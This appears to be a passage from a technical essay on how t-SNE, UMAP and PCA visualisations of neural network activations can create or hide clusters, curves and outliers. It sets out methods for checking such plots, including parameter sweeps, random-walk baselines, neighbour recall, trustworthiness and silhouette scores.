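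The gaps between clumps sometimes reflect real distances, but you can't tell from the plot alone when they do. The same essay plots three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities the clusters looked equally far apart, while a perplexity of 50 showed the distances well. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tried showed them well. If a dataset has clusters of different sizes, there may be no single perplexity that gets all the gaps right.

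The user can also widen the gaps directly by raising the exaggeration factor, as Böhm and colleagues did with the MNIST digits. *Efficient Algorithms for t-distributed Stochastic Neighborhood Embedding* (2017) describes a version that raises it only near the end of the run, to make the clusters easier to tell apart.

Two groups can look clearly separated in a plot even when they occupy the same place in the original data. Arora and colleagues proved that t-SNE can isolate one of two Gaussian clouds with the same centre if one is between 1.5 and 10 times as spread out as the other. Nearly all of the tighter cloud then forms its own visible cluster. In the Distill version of this set-up, one group of 75 points was 50 times as tight as the other, and at a perplexity of 50 the looser group formed a ring around it. A reader could easily mistake the ring for a cycle, but it appears only because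 the outer points are all about equally far from the inner group.

### Strong and weak clusters with the same plot

The silhouette score measures how separate a set of clusters is. For point $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and $b_i$ its average distance to the points of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

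and the score of the whole clustering is the average over all points. It is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart, around 0 when there is hardly any separation, and negative when points tend to lie closer to another cluster than to their own.

Suppose a layer's activations form two clusters, with a distance of 1 between any two activations in the same cluster and 3 between any two in different clusters. The silhouette score is $(3-1)/3$, or 0.67, and most people would call the clusters well separated.

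Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to $\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$ and $\sqrt{109}\approx10.44$, and the score drops to $0.39/10.44$, or about 0.04. In the full space, an activation is now almost as far from its own cluster as from the other one.

The t-SNE plot does not change, because the constant cancels from the neighbour probabilities at every width. t-SNE's search for the width that gives the chosen perplexity therefore ends at the same width as before.

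Such data can be constructed by giving every activation its own extra dimension and moving it $\sqrt{50}$ along that dimension. Any two activations then differ by $\sqrt{50}$ in two new directions, which adds exactly $50+50=100$ to their squared distance. Adding exactly the same amount to every pair takes nearly as many dimensions as there are points, so a layer with 512 numbers has too few for 3,000 inputs. But independent noise in many dimensions has a similar effect, because it adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

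*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* turns this into a general theorem. The paper proves that for any dataset divided into clusters with a positive silhouette score, and for any smaller positive score, another dataset has that smaller score and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. Changing the perplexity reveals that the clumps in Wattenberg and colleagues' plot of random points are artifacts, but it cannot distinguish between these two datasets.

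The experimenters also built such an impostor from real data, gene measurements from 2,638 single cells with 50 numbers per cell. They scaled down all the squared distances so that the largest was a small number $\varepsilon$, added 1 to each, and computed positions that fit the new distances. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, no two distances differ by more than half a per cent. The t-SNE plots of the original and the impostor were very hard to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters were far weaker.

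Many researchers run PCA before t-SNE, which could in principle reveal an impostor. In a test with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, PCA made the cancellation inexact, but datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar plots.

Nearly identical data can also give very different plots. The experimenters started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by no more than about 1 per cent. t-SNE produced strikingly different plots depending on the changes. This shows that t-SNE can turn very small differences into prominent shapes when all the distances are nearly equal, which is common in data with many dimensions. The experimenters chose the changes deliberately, so ordinary noise might not have the same effect.

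The impostor's clusters are false only if a cluster has to be separated from the others by a large distance. If a cluster is a set of points that are one another's neighbours, t-SNE has drawn the impostor correctly. Adding a constant never changes which of two points is nearer, so every cell has the same nearest neighbours in the impostor as in the original. A classifier that labels each cell by its nearest neighbour would therefore be equally accurate on both.

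*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* defends t-SNE by suggesting that ignoring a constant added to all the squared distances may help to filter out noise. Suppose that a layer represents "duck" and "horse" at two fixed positions, and every photograph adds its own irrelevant detail in hundreds of other dimensions. The detail makes all the distances large and nearly equal, so the silhouette score is close to 0. t-SNE is mostly unaffected by this detail and shows two clumps, matching the two positions in the layer. One of the paper's experiments sampled points from two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. The distances between points became more nearly equal as the dimension rose, but the t-SNE plots looked much the same.

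This defence seems right to me, but it only supports the claim that the groups differ. A claim that the network separates them strongly or keeps them "far apart" needs a silhouette score from the full space. That score can be low even when the groups are real, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the clumps are an artefact, but held-out data can show whether they are.

### Added points and outliers

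A single extra point can make real clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. The same paper describes 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE separated easily. When the experimenters added one point at the average of all the others, the two clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot, though the PCA plot still showed them. The same thing happened with 1,000 and 5,000 points.

In a space with many dimensions, the average can be closer to most points than those points are to each other. If each of the 2,000 coordinates has a variance of 1, two points from the same cloud are about $\sqrt{4000}\approx63$ apart, but each is only about $\sqrt{2000}\approx45$ from the cloud's centre. If the two clouds are fairly close together, the overall average is not much farther away. A point added there therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of almost every other point. t-SNE gives it a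 large share of each point's neighbour probability and takes that share from the point's real neighbours, so all the dots crowd around the added point.

At a perplexity of 1, the whole share goes to the added point. The paper proves that t-SNE cannot then distinguish a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 from one whose points are all equally far apart. The evidence for ordinary perplexities is experimental.

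The experimenters placed these points to do damage, but a researcher could insert one by accident by adding the average activation to the table so that it appears in the plot as a reference mark. Leaving averages out of a t-SNE run is safer.

t-SNE also hides points that are very far from the rest. The paper measures how extreme an outlier is by taking the widest empty strip that separates it from all the other points and dividing the strip's width by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). This number has no upper limit in the full space, but in a finished t-SNE plot with many points it cannot exceed about 3.3, whatever the data.

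t-SNE can hide outliers because it gives every point a minimum total probability of being another point's neighbour. If an outlier's dot were very far away, its similarities on the page would be almost zero while its probabilities were not, so t-SNE moves the dot closer to reduce the mismatch. In the experiments the number seldom exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of other points. In one test on 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, but t-SNE mixed them with the rest. An input that produces a very unusual activation could be hidden in the same way, so PCA or a simple list of distances is a better way to look for one.

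Both effects appeared in activations from a real language model. The experimenters ran 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics through RoBERTa, which gave 1,024 numbers per article. They then added 220 harmful points, about 10 per cent of the dataset. Each was a mixture of a cluster centre and the average of ten random articles, which connected articles from different topics. Adding these points could halve the silhouette score of the original articles in the t-SNE plot. The location of the added points mattered more than their number, since adding 1,100 distant outliers, about 50 per cent of the dataset, did not degrade the topic clusters at all.

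### How far UMAP has the same faults

The paper's theorems cover only t-SNE, but its preliminary experiments suggest that UMAP has most of the same faults to different degrees.

UMAP's plot of the single-cell impostor looked much like its plot of the original, with the same clusters in different positions. This makes sense, because UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, which are the same in the impostor as in the original. Only the strengths of the links change, and Damrich and Hamprecht's experiments suggest that those hardly matter. UMAP was about as unstable as t-SNE on the 200 almost equidistant points.

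Adding a single point damaged UMAP plots less than t-SNE plots, although adding several could change the shapes of UMAP's clusters considerably. A single point probably does less damage because UMAP limits the strength of each link. With default settings, a point's links have a total strength of about 3.9 and the link to its nearest neighbour can have a strength of at most 1, so most of the total stays with the other neighbours.

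UMAP is, if anything, worse than t-SNE at showing outliers. t-SNE usually leaves them at the edge of a cluster, but UMAP tends to put them inside, which could make the topic clusters in the BBC articles less distinct. UMAP links every point, even an outlier, to its nearest neighbour at full strength, and this probably pulls outliers in. So when a t-SNE plot and a UMAP plot agree, the pattern is less likely to be an accident of one method, but the agreement is poor evidence that the clusters are strong or that there are no outliers.

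### Clusters that t-SNE hides

t-SNE also fails to show clusters in some datasets that nobody has tampered with. Yang and colleagues collected five such datasets, ranging from 58,000 records with nine numbers each to 11 million simulated particle collisions with 28 numbers each. To show that the data were well clustered, they computed a similarity for every pair of points and arranged the similarities in a table sorted by cluster. High similarities fell mostly into blocks along the diagonal, so similar points mostly belonged to the same cluster.

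They ran t-SNE for 10,000 steps, ten times the default. Three plots each looked like a single diamond filled with many small pieces, one was nearly a plain ball, and the plot of the particle collision data was what they call a hairball. On the three smallest datasets they also tried perplexities from 10 to 150, and the major clusters still did not appear.

More computing time would not have helped t-SNE show the clusters, because layouts that hid them had a lower KL divergence, which t-SNE minimises. To test whether t-SNE had failed to find the best layout, Yang and colleagues tried two other optimisation algorithms. These mostly reached lower values of the KL divergence, but the clusters were no clearer. A different method, Stochastic Cluster Embedding, did show the clusters clearly, but its layouts had a higher KL divergence on all three datasets.

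Yang, Chen and Corander have an interest in this comparison, since they developed the winning method with two colleagues (*Stochastic cluster embedding*). That doesn't affect the KL values, which anyone can recompute, but they chose the datasets, which are also very large for the perplexities they used. Thirty neighbours are 1 per cent of 3,000 activations but only about 0.05 per cent of 58,000 records, so t-SNE used information about tiny neighbourhoods and very little about how they join into big clusters. I expect this kind of failure less often with a few thousand activations. With hundreds of thousands, a plot full of small fragments may well hide a few large groups.

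### What two dimensions cannot hold

Some of these faults come from t-SNE's particular formulas, and a better method might avoid them. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, studied which faults no method can avoid. They start from a neighbour graph, which links two points if they count as neighbours. A plot preserves the graph if, for some distance $r$, all linked points are closer together than $r$ and all unlinked points are at least $\alpha r$ apart. With $\alpha=1$, a reader could recover every link by measuring distances in the plot. With smaller values, some unlinked points can be closer together than some linked ones.

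They proved that for nearly all graphs with $n$ points, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to $\log n$, even with overlap. Their measure, the doubling dimension, also applies to curved and other unusual spaces, and is 3 for a flat page. In Euclidean space with $\alpha=1$, nearly all graphs need many more dimensions, at least $n/15-1/4$, or about 200 for 3,000 points.

Here, "nearly all graphs" means nearly all possible patterns of links, counted equally, as if a coin toss decided whether each pair of points were neighbours. In a typical graph of this kind with 3,000 points, each point has about 1,500 neighbours, which is nothing like the neighbour graph of a layer's activations. Snoeck and colleagues therefore also studied graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours. Nearly all of these need a dimension that grows almost as fast as $\log n$.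 But for 3,000 points with 30 neighbours each and $\alpha=1$, their formula gives a minimum of only about 1.3, which doesn't rule out a two-dimensional plot. Their result describes what happens as datasets grow, and doesn't prove that a particular plot of 3,000 activations is wrong.

Clear clusters help only to a limited extent. In Snoeck and colleagues' model of clustered data, links are more common within clusters than between them. If every point is linked to all the others in its cluster and $\alpha$ is at most 1, the minimum dimension depends on the number of clusters and no longer on the number of points, $n$. If the plot must also leave a gap between the distances of neighbours and non-neighbours ($\alpha>1$), the minimum grows with $\log n$ again, however pronounced the clusters are.

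The impossibility result is compatible with the proofs that t-SNE separates round, distant clusters, because it concerns exactly which points are a point's neighbours, while those proofs concern only which cluster the point belongs to. A plot can put every point in the right cluster and still misplace most of the neighbours within each cluster. Snoeck and colleagues leave open how many neighbourhoods a two-dimensional plot can keep if it doesn't have to keep them all. A researcher can measure this for a particular plot with neighbour recall.

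## Curves and shapes that PCA creates

PCA can create shapes even though it has no hyperparameters (settings) to tune. It turns almost any gradually changing data into waves and arches. It also ranks directions by variance, which is often a poor guide to what the network uses. Many researchers treat PCA as the safe choice because it has no perplexity to tune, gives the same plot every time and never draws two points farther apart than they really are. *Minute-scale oscillatory sequences in medial entorhinal cortex*, a study of brain recordings, correctly lists avoiding the hyperparameters that nonlinear methods need as an advantage of PCA, and this is no reason to doubt the study's result.

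### Why gradual change produces waves

The rows of an activation table often have a natural order, such as successive frames of a game or words of a text. Neighbouring rows are usually similar and distant rows less so. Suppose the similarity of two rows depends only on how many steps apart they are.

PCA can work from a table of similarities between rows just as well as from the covariance matrix of the columns. An eigenvector of this table is a pattern over time that gives each row's position along one component. Multiplying a pattern by the table replaces each value with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights everywhere. If the pattern is an eigenvector, this changes its size but not its shape.

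Smoothing a sine wave reduces its height but leaves it a sine wave. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, a wave that repeats every 20 steps keeps 98 per cent of its height, while one that repeats every 4 steps keeps half. The slowest waves shrink least, so they become the first principal components, whatever the data represent. This pattern is slightly distorted by the two ends of a record, but the distortion is smaller in longer records.

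PCA produces a ring when similarity follows a cyclic order, such as that of the days of the week. If the similarity between two days' activations depends only on how far apart the days are around the week, and falls with that distance, the first two components are a sine and a cosine with one cycle per week. These form a circle when plotted against each other. The ring of days found in language models may therefore show little more than that neighbouring days have similar activations.

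Shinn (2023) called such waves phantom oscillations in a PNAS paper. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that Shinn showed PCA produces oscillating components from signals that are smooth in time or space, or that occur at shifted times, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) makes 1,000 copies of a jagged signal of 250 numbers, shifts each copy by a random amount, and runs PCA on them. The components are sine waves, although the signal has no rhythm. Random shifts make every position statistically alike, so the covariance between two positions depends only on the gap between them. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) derives a similar link between principal components and waves for physical systems in which all positions are alike.

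Because many datasets are smooth, very different datasets can have nearly the same components. Dyer and Kording conclude that it is hard to tell from the components alone where a pattern came from. A more specialised method doesn't necessarily help, and they cite evidence that jPCA, a variant that looks for rotations, finds them even in data that have none.

### The arch of a random walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated what PCA does to a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step:

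$$x_t=x_{t-1}+\xi_t$$

In a space with many dimensions, two random steps are almost always nearly at right angles. By Pythagoras, a random walk of 100 steps of length 1 therefore ends about $\sqrt{100}=10$ from its start, and its halfway point is about $\sqrt{50}\approx7.1$ from both the start and the end. If these three points lay along a straight path, the start and end would be about 14.1 apart. Because they are only about 10 apart, the points form a triangle with a right angle at the halfway point, and a two-dimensional plot of them has to show a bend. The bend appears even though the walk never turned back and kept getting farther from its start.

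For a walk of $n$ steps, the position along component $k$ at step $t$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_k}{n}}\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),\qquad \lambda_k\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first component traces half a wave, moving from one extreme to the other, and the second traces a full wave, going out and coming back. Since $\cos2\theta=2\cos^2\theta-1$, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which is the arch. The first and third components give an S, and the second and third give a curve that crosses itself to form a loop. Curves like these, which combine two oscillations of different frequencies, are called Lissajous curves. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps of a random walk in 10,000 dimensions, the result was almost indistinguishable from the formula.

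When a PCA plot of frames from one game forms an arch, the second component separates the middle of the game from both the beginning and the end. A researcher might conclude that the agent enters a special planning phase halfway through, even if the activations have only drifted.

A high share of explained variance gives no protection. The series $1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots$ adds up to $\pi^2/6$, so component $k$ of a long random walk explains a share of

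$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

The first component explains 61 per cent of the variance and the second explains 15 per cent. Someone who sees this total of 76 per cent on the axis labels will probably think that the data lie close to a plane, even though each of the 1,000 steps went in a new direction.

The formula requires many more dimensions than steps, but a simulation with 1,000 of each produced the same curves with more noise. A pull towards a central point affects the curves more. When each of 1,000 steps pulled the walk back by 0.01 per cent of its distance from the centre, the curves hardly changed. At 0.1 per cent they began to deviate visibly, and at 10 per cent they were unrecognisable. So the artefact is likely if rows stay similar over much of the record, but not if they become unrelated after a few steps.

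### Random walks and real training

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also recorded the roughly 25 million weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier, as it learned to label photographs. They reduced the weights to 30,000 numbers by random projection and ran PCA. The plotted paths were almost identical to those of a random walk. The share of variance explained by each component also matched, except that the first component's share was much larger, as it would be for a random walk with a steady drift in one direction.

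The finished network labelled 71 per cent of the test photographs correctly, so it had learned something in training. The curves in the plot could not show this, because a random walk with the same drift would have produced much the same curves. Earlier researchers had noticed that two components hold most of the variance in training paths, but this is also true of a random walk. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped*, a blog post, uses a 2016 paper on training paths as an example of how PCA can make a walk appear to go in circles.

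The same calculation applies to activations. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so the activations for one input form a path from layer to layer. According to *The purposeful drunkard*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, if this path behaves like a random walk, the researcher has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

### A turning point confirmed without PCA

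Some bends are meaningful. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on sequences of number pairs, with each sequence generated by a hidden linear rule. The model had to work out the rule from the earlier pairs and predict the next number. Each model was trained on between one and 32,768 different rules, or on an unlimited supply. It could do well by memorising its rules or by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that also works for new rules.

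The experimenters saved each model's predictions on 512 sequences at 2,203 points in training and ran PCA on the predictions from all the models together. In the plot, models trained on an intermediate number of rules first moved towards ridge regression, then turned towards memorisation. The first two components explained only 27.5 per cent of the variance, and the turn looked like the bends that PCA creates by itself.

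Carroll and colleagues discuss this problem and say they trust the turn only because it agrees with another measurement, which doesn't involve a projection. They tested each model on rules from outside its training set. For the intermediate models, the error on these rules fell and then rose again, and its lowest point coincided with the turning point of the second component.

The timing makes the agreement more convincing. The error was lowest after 2,570 steps for the model with 16 rules, and after 14,700 steps for the one with 128. All the models were saved at the same points in training, so bends caused only by the order of the rows should have appeared at about the same time in every model.

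Even if PCA has no settings, the choice of rows affects the shapes much as a setting would. Carroll and colleagues normally combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others that were denser early in training. Using only the evenly spaced ones gave noticeably different curves.

### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Suppose a layer represents two yes-or-no properties with two numbers. The first number is 3 or −3 and the second is 1 or −1, independently of each other. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the first property accounts for 90 per cent of the total. But the next layer can recover both without error, and can give them equal influence by multiplying the second number by 3. Variance measures how far a property moves the activations, but the property's effect on the next layer also depends on that layer's weights.

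The experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* are a real case in which PCA showed an easy property but not a hard one. The easy property was the value of one of 32 binary inputs, and the hard property was whether the sum of four others was odd. Each contributed to exactly one output. Flipping the network's answer about the hard property took much smaller changes to the activations than flipping its answer about the easy one, because the activations for the hard property's two values lay closer together.

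The order of learning explains part of the difference in variance. The network learned the easy property almost at once, but the variance due to it kept growing long afterwards, particularly while the network was learning the hard one. Training on the hard property first reduced the difference but did not eliminate it. The rest arises because a hard property can be calculated in several ways, which leave different intermediate patterns in the activations. When the experimenters trained the hard property first and also counted all the variance due to its four inputs, the difference disappeared.

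Properties present in 10 per cent of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half of them, although the network got both kinds right every time. In transformers that output several properties in sequence, earlier ones generally explained more variance.

No simple rule corrects for these effects, and a researcher can't assume that the largest components show the simplest properties. ResNet image classifiers represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In some small networks trained with a particular combination of methods, the harder property accounted for slightly more variance than the easier one.

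Lampinen and colleagues later showed that the same bias affects comparisons between networks. They used representational similarity analysis, which measures whether the same pairs of inputs have similar activations in both networks. By this measure, a network trained on both properties was very similar to one trained only on the easy property and very different from one trained only on the hard property. The networks were small and the tasks artificial, so the gap may be a different size in large models. But Lampinen and colleagues cite Fel and others (2024), who observed similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

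A system can calculate correctly even when a plot of its internal values would show no structure. Homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, is an extreme example, because the encrypted numbers look like noise.

### How to check a PCA plot

If the rows have an order, the plot needs a comparison with random data that change equally gradually. One way to make such data is to take the differences between successive activations, shuffle them, and add them up again from the same starting point. This gives a random walk with the same start, end and step sizes as the real activations. The researcher repeats this perhaps 100 times and runs the same PCA on each walk. If the walks produce similar arches with similar shares of the variance, gradual drift is enough to explain the real arch and its share.

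For activations that keep returning to the same region, phase randomisation is a better comparison than a random walk, which wanders too far. The method splits each column into waves of different frequencies, keeps their heights, shifts each wave by a random amount, and adds them up again. This leaves each column as smooth as before but removes anything that happened at a particular moment. *Monte Carlo SSA* describes a similar test for climate records, comparing apparent cycles with "coloured" noise, in which some frequencies are stronger than others.

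Shuffling the rows is too weak a comparison because it destroys the smoothness, so almost any ordered record will look special beside the shuffled data. Phase randomisation also has a weakness if it treats each column separately, because it then removes the relationships between columns. A higher variance share in the real data may then only mean that some columns rise and fall together.

The next step is to plot at least the first four components against time. If they form one, two, three and four half-waves, and their shares of the variance fall roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16, the plot probably shows only gradual change. Later components may also contain a property that the first two leave out, as they did for the hard property.

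Another test is to run the same process again and project the second run onto the axes found from the first, without recalculating them. Two unrelated random walks drift in different directions, so the second should hardly spread out along the first one's axes. *The purposeful drunkard* recommends being suspicious of any attractive picture from a method that fits its axes to the data, and in this test the axes are not fitted to the second run.

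The caption should state how much variance the plotted components explain in both the real data and the random walks used for comparison. If the share is 70 per cent for the real data and between 65 and 78 per cent for the random walks, readers can see that 70 per cent is not unusually high.

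## Varying the settings and measuring the distortion

t-SNE and UMAP each take seconds or minutes to run on a few thousand activations, so redrawing a plot with other settings is an easy first check. Some distortions appear at every setting, though, and finding those requires comparing the plot with the original activations.

### How to run a sweep

A sweep is a planned series of runs with different settings. For the 3,000 animal photographs, the perplexities might be 5, 15, 30, 100 and 300 (a tenth of the sample), and UMAP's `n_neighbors` can take the same values. The perplexity has to be below the number of points. In one of the Distill essay's examples it wasn't, and t-SNE merged two clusters that were far apart in the data. For larger datasets, a common rule of thumb is to include a perplexity of about 1 per cent of the sample, which pulls related groups together but loses some fine detail.

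The starting positions largely determine where separate clumps end up relative to one another, so at each perplexity the researcher runs t-SNE from five random starts and once from a PCA start, which uses the first two principal components scaled down to a very small spread. With a random start, the relative positions of the clumps are meaningless, as Coda and colleagues point out. A PCA start usually keeps the broad arrangement of the data without losing more of the close neighbours than a random start does. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) cites Kobak and Linderman (2021) for the benefit of such informed starts. But a small, isolated group adds little to the variance, so PCA may start it in the middle of the other points, and it can stay there.

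Each run also has to last long enough. In Distill's examples, t-SNE runs stopped after 10 to 120 steps show two simple clusters as thin lines or single points. No fixed number of steps is enough for every dataset, so the practical test is to run t-SNE for twice as long and see whether the dots still move. The extra steps should come after early exaggeration. Coda and colleagues warn that too long an exaggeration phase can form false clusters in weakly clustered data. With hundreds of thousands of points, the learning rate (the size of each step) may also need to be higher, since the older default of 200 can leave one cluster in several fragments. De Bodt and colleagues advise leaving most other technical settings alone.

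The researcher should also vary the inputs. Repeating the runs on five random draws, each containing 80 per cent of the photographs, can show whether a clump depends on a few odd inputs. Each draw should be made without replacement. The usual bootstrap draws with replacement, and two copies of one photograph are at distance zero, so t-SNE would produce small clumps of duplicates. If PCA reduces the activations to 50 numbers before t-SNE, other values are worth trying, especially if the discarded components hold much of the variance.

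Six starts and five subsamples at each of five perplexities make 55 plots, which is too many to compare fairly by eye. Viewers' preferences can also bias the comparison. In a study cited by de Bodt and colleagues, users preferred plots that "catch the eye", and clear separation between classes was one of the features that made plots eye-catching.

It is safer to choose a numerical measure in advance. The researcher records which photographs belong to which clump in the original plot. In every later run, a program finds the ten nearest dots to each dot and calculates what percentage come from the same original clump as that dot. With two clumps of equal size, the average is about 50 per cent if the new layout is unrelated to the original clumps and nearly 100 if it separates them cleanly. Rotating or flipping the plot does not change the score. The score also stays near 100 if a clump breaks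 into several pieces, so someone should look at the plots too.

For each run, the researcher records the software version, the perplexity, the seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices), the initialization method, the number of steps and this count. The final KL divergence helps find the best of several runs at one perplexity, but it can't be compared across perplexities, because changing the perplexity changes the probabilities that t-SNE fits. De Bodt and colleagues also want papers to state the range of settings tried and whether something seen in a plot prompted a later analysis.

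### What a sweep can and cannot show

Varying the settings reveals clusters that appear at only one setting. The false clusters in Distill's random cloud disappeared at a perplexity of 30, and the broken trefoil knots differed between runs at a perplexity of 2.

A pattern passes the test if it holds over a broad range of perplexities suited to its size, even if it disappears at others. A group of 50 photographs can't be expected to stand apart at a perplexity of 300, since each point then has about 300 effective neighbours and at least 250 of them lie outside the group. Large groups can break up when the perplexity is too low. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) plotted 19,029 brain fibres from eight known bundles, and at the default perplexity of 30 the bundles came out in pieces. A search for the perplexity that best kept each bundle connected and apart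 from the others gave 606. At 4,609, several bundles that had been well separated moved close together.

Exaggerated separation can also persist when the perplexity is varied, because the impostor datasets' plots match the originals' at every perplexity. Milder distortions persist too. In Distill's plots of two parallel lines of points, both lines appeared nearly correctly over a range of perplexities, but even the best plots bent them slightly outwards.

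Runs may also agree because they started from much the same layout. According to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, UMAP starts from Laplacian eigenmaps by default and most t-SNE programs start from PCA, so changing only the seed leaves the starting layout much the same. Suppose PCA places the seal clump next to the duck clump because both sets of photographs have blue backgrounds. Five t-SNE runs may all leave the clumps side by side, and the researcher may count this as five separate confirmations even though the placement came from PCA. If the clumps also end up adjacent from five random starting layouts, a shared starting layout can't be the reason.

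Comparing the plot with the output of a clustering algorithm has a similar weakness. Popular software for gene data builds one neighbour graph and passes it to both the clustering algorithm and UMAP, so any fault in the graph affects both results.

### Counting the neighbours that survive

If $N_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ activations nearest to activation $i$, and $M_k(i)$ is the set of the $k$ dots nearest to its dot, the neighbour recall is

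$$R_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

With 1,001 activations and $k=10$, a point's recall is 0.6 if 6 of its 10 nearest activations are still among its 10 nearest dots. If the layout is unrelated to the data, each of the other 1,000 points has a 10 in 1,000 chance of being one of its 10 nearest dots, so the expected recall is 0.01.

The chance level is $k/(n-1)$, so it falls as the dataset grows. Standard t-SNE's recall of 0.34 on the 70,000 MNIST digits is far above the chance level of 0.0002, though it looks poor on its own. A caption that gives the recall should therefore also give $k$ and $n$.

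The plot should be compared with the original activations, even if t-SNE received only 50 principal components. Otherwise the measurement omits the distortion from PCA, which on large gene datasets can by itself replace many of the nearest neighbours.

Readers can't judge from a recall of 0.3 or 0.6 whether a plot is good enough, even if they know the chance level. De Bodt and colleagues point out that the best score any two-dimensional plot of a given dataset could reach is usually unknown. They consider such scores useful for comparing plots but hard to interpret alone. A PCA plot of the same activations provides one rough reference point. Another is a t-SNE plot made after shuffling each of the 512 columns separately, which destroys the relationships between columns.

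### How far wrong the misplaced neighbours are

Recall treats a near miss and a gross error alike. If a point keeps 6 of its 10 neighbours, four strangers have taken the other places, and it matters whether they were its 11th to 14th nearest activations or came from the far side of the full space. Trustworthiness takes this into account:

$$T_k=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_i\;\sum_{j\in M_k(i)\setminus N_k(i)}(r_{ij}-k)$$

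The inner sum covers the false neighbours, the dots that are close to $i$ in the plot but whose activations are not among the $k$ nearest to $i$. The rank $r_{ij}$ is 1 for the activation nearest to $i$, 2 for the next, and so on. The fraction in front scales the sum so that the worst possible plot scores 0.

For one point among 1,001, with $k=10$, the largest possible penalty is 9,855. If four of the point's 10 neighbours in the plot are false, its recall is 0.6 whatever their ranks. If those ranks are 11, 12, 13 and 14, the penalty is $1+2+3+4=10$ and the trustworthiness is 0.999. If they are all near 500, the penalty is about 1,960 and the trustworthiness is 0.80.

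Random layouts score about 0.5 on trustworthiness here because the points they place next to each other are, on average, only moderately far apart in the original activation space. A score of 0.8 is therefore less impressive than it would be if random layouts scored 0.

Continuity uses the same formula for lost neighbours. The inner sum covers activations that are in $N_k(i)$ but not in $M_k(i)$, and $r_{ij}$ becomes the rank of their distance from $i$ in the plot. Continuity is low when the plot separates neighbours, as t-SNE did with the trefoil knot, and trustworthiness is low when it places non-neighbours close together, as PCA does when groups overlap.

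All these measures concern neighbours. For the broad layout, researchers often use the rank correlation between distances in the full space and distances in the plot. They rank the $N$ pairs of points by distance in each space, take the difference $d$ between each pair's two ranks, and compute

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

Three activations with distances AB = 1, BC = 2 and AC = 3 might appear in the plot with AB = 1, BC = 5 and AC = 4. BC and AC have swapped ranks, so the sum of squared rank differences is 2 and the rank correlation is $1-12/24=0.5$. A sample of 1,000 points gives 499,500 pairs, which is more than enough to estimate the correlation.

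A plot can have a high rank correlation and still be useless, because most pairs of points in a large dataset are far apart and dominate the correlation. de Bodt and colleagues plotted 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by 768 numbers from a language model. t-SNE and UMAP grouped the paragraphs by topic, such as video games or mathematics. PCA and multidimensional scaling (MDS), a method designed to reproduce all the distances, gave blurred plots without useful structure. Yet across the review's four datasets, PCA and MDS had the best correlations between distances, and t-SNE had the best neighbour recall.

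These scores all depend only on the order of the distances, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every squared distance. A plot therefore gets the same scores whether it is compared with the original data or with an impostor made this way. To find out whether a plot exaggerates the gap between two groups, the researcher has to compute the groups' silhouette score twice, once from the plotted points and once from the activations. If the score is 0.7 in the plot and 0.05 in the full space, most of the visible separation comes from t-SNE.

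### Which dots to distrust

Average recall can hide a badly placed region. If three quarters of the points keep 8 of their 10 neighbours and the rest keep none, the average is still 0.6. Colouring each dot by its own recall shows which parts of the plot are unreliable. If the dots with low recall all lie along a bridge between two clumps, the bridge needs checking before anyone calls it a transition.

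Several methods for single-cell data add a statistical test to such scores. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* (2024) compares each cell's neighbours before and after the projection. It flags cells whose neighbourhoods agree too poorly and suggests choosing the t-SNE or UMAP settings that leave the fewest flagged cells. *EMBEDR* (Johnson, Kath and Mani, 2022) also runs the projection on noise data and estimates, for each cell, how often noise would be placed as faithfully as that cell.

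*Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (Liu, Ma and Zhong, 2025) instead examines where t-SNE would place activations that lie between the existing ones. Suppose we add one activation and move it steadily from the water animals to the land animals in the full space, while t-SNE finds the best place for its dot and all the other dots stay fixed. The dot may stay with the water animals for most of the way and then jump. This jump makes two groups that merge gradually look separate. The method gives each point a score for how easily a small change would make its dot jump, and another score for small false groups of the kind that low perplexities produce.

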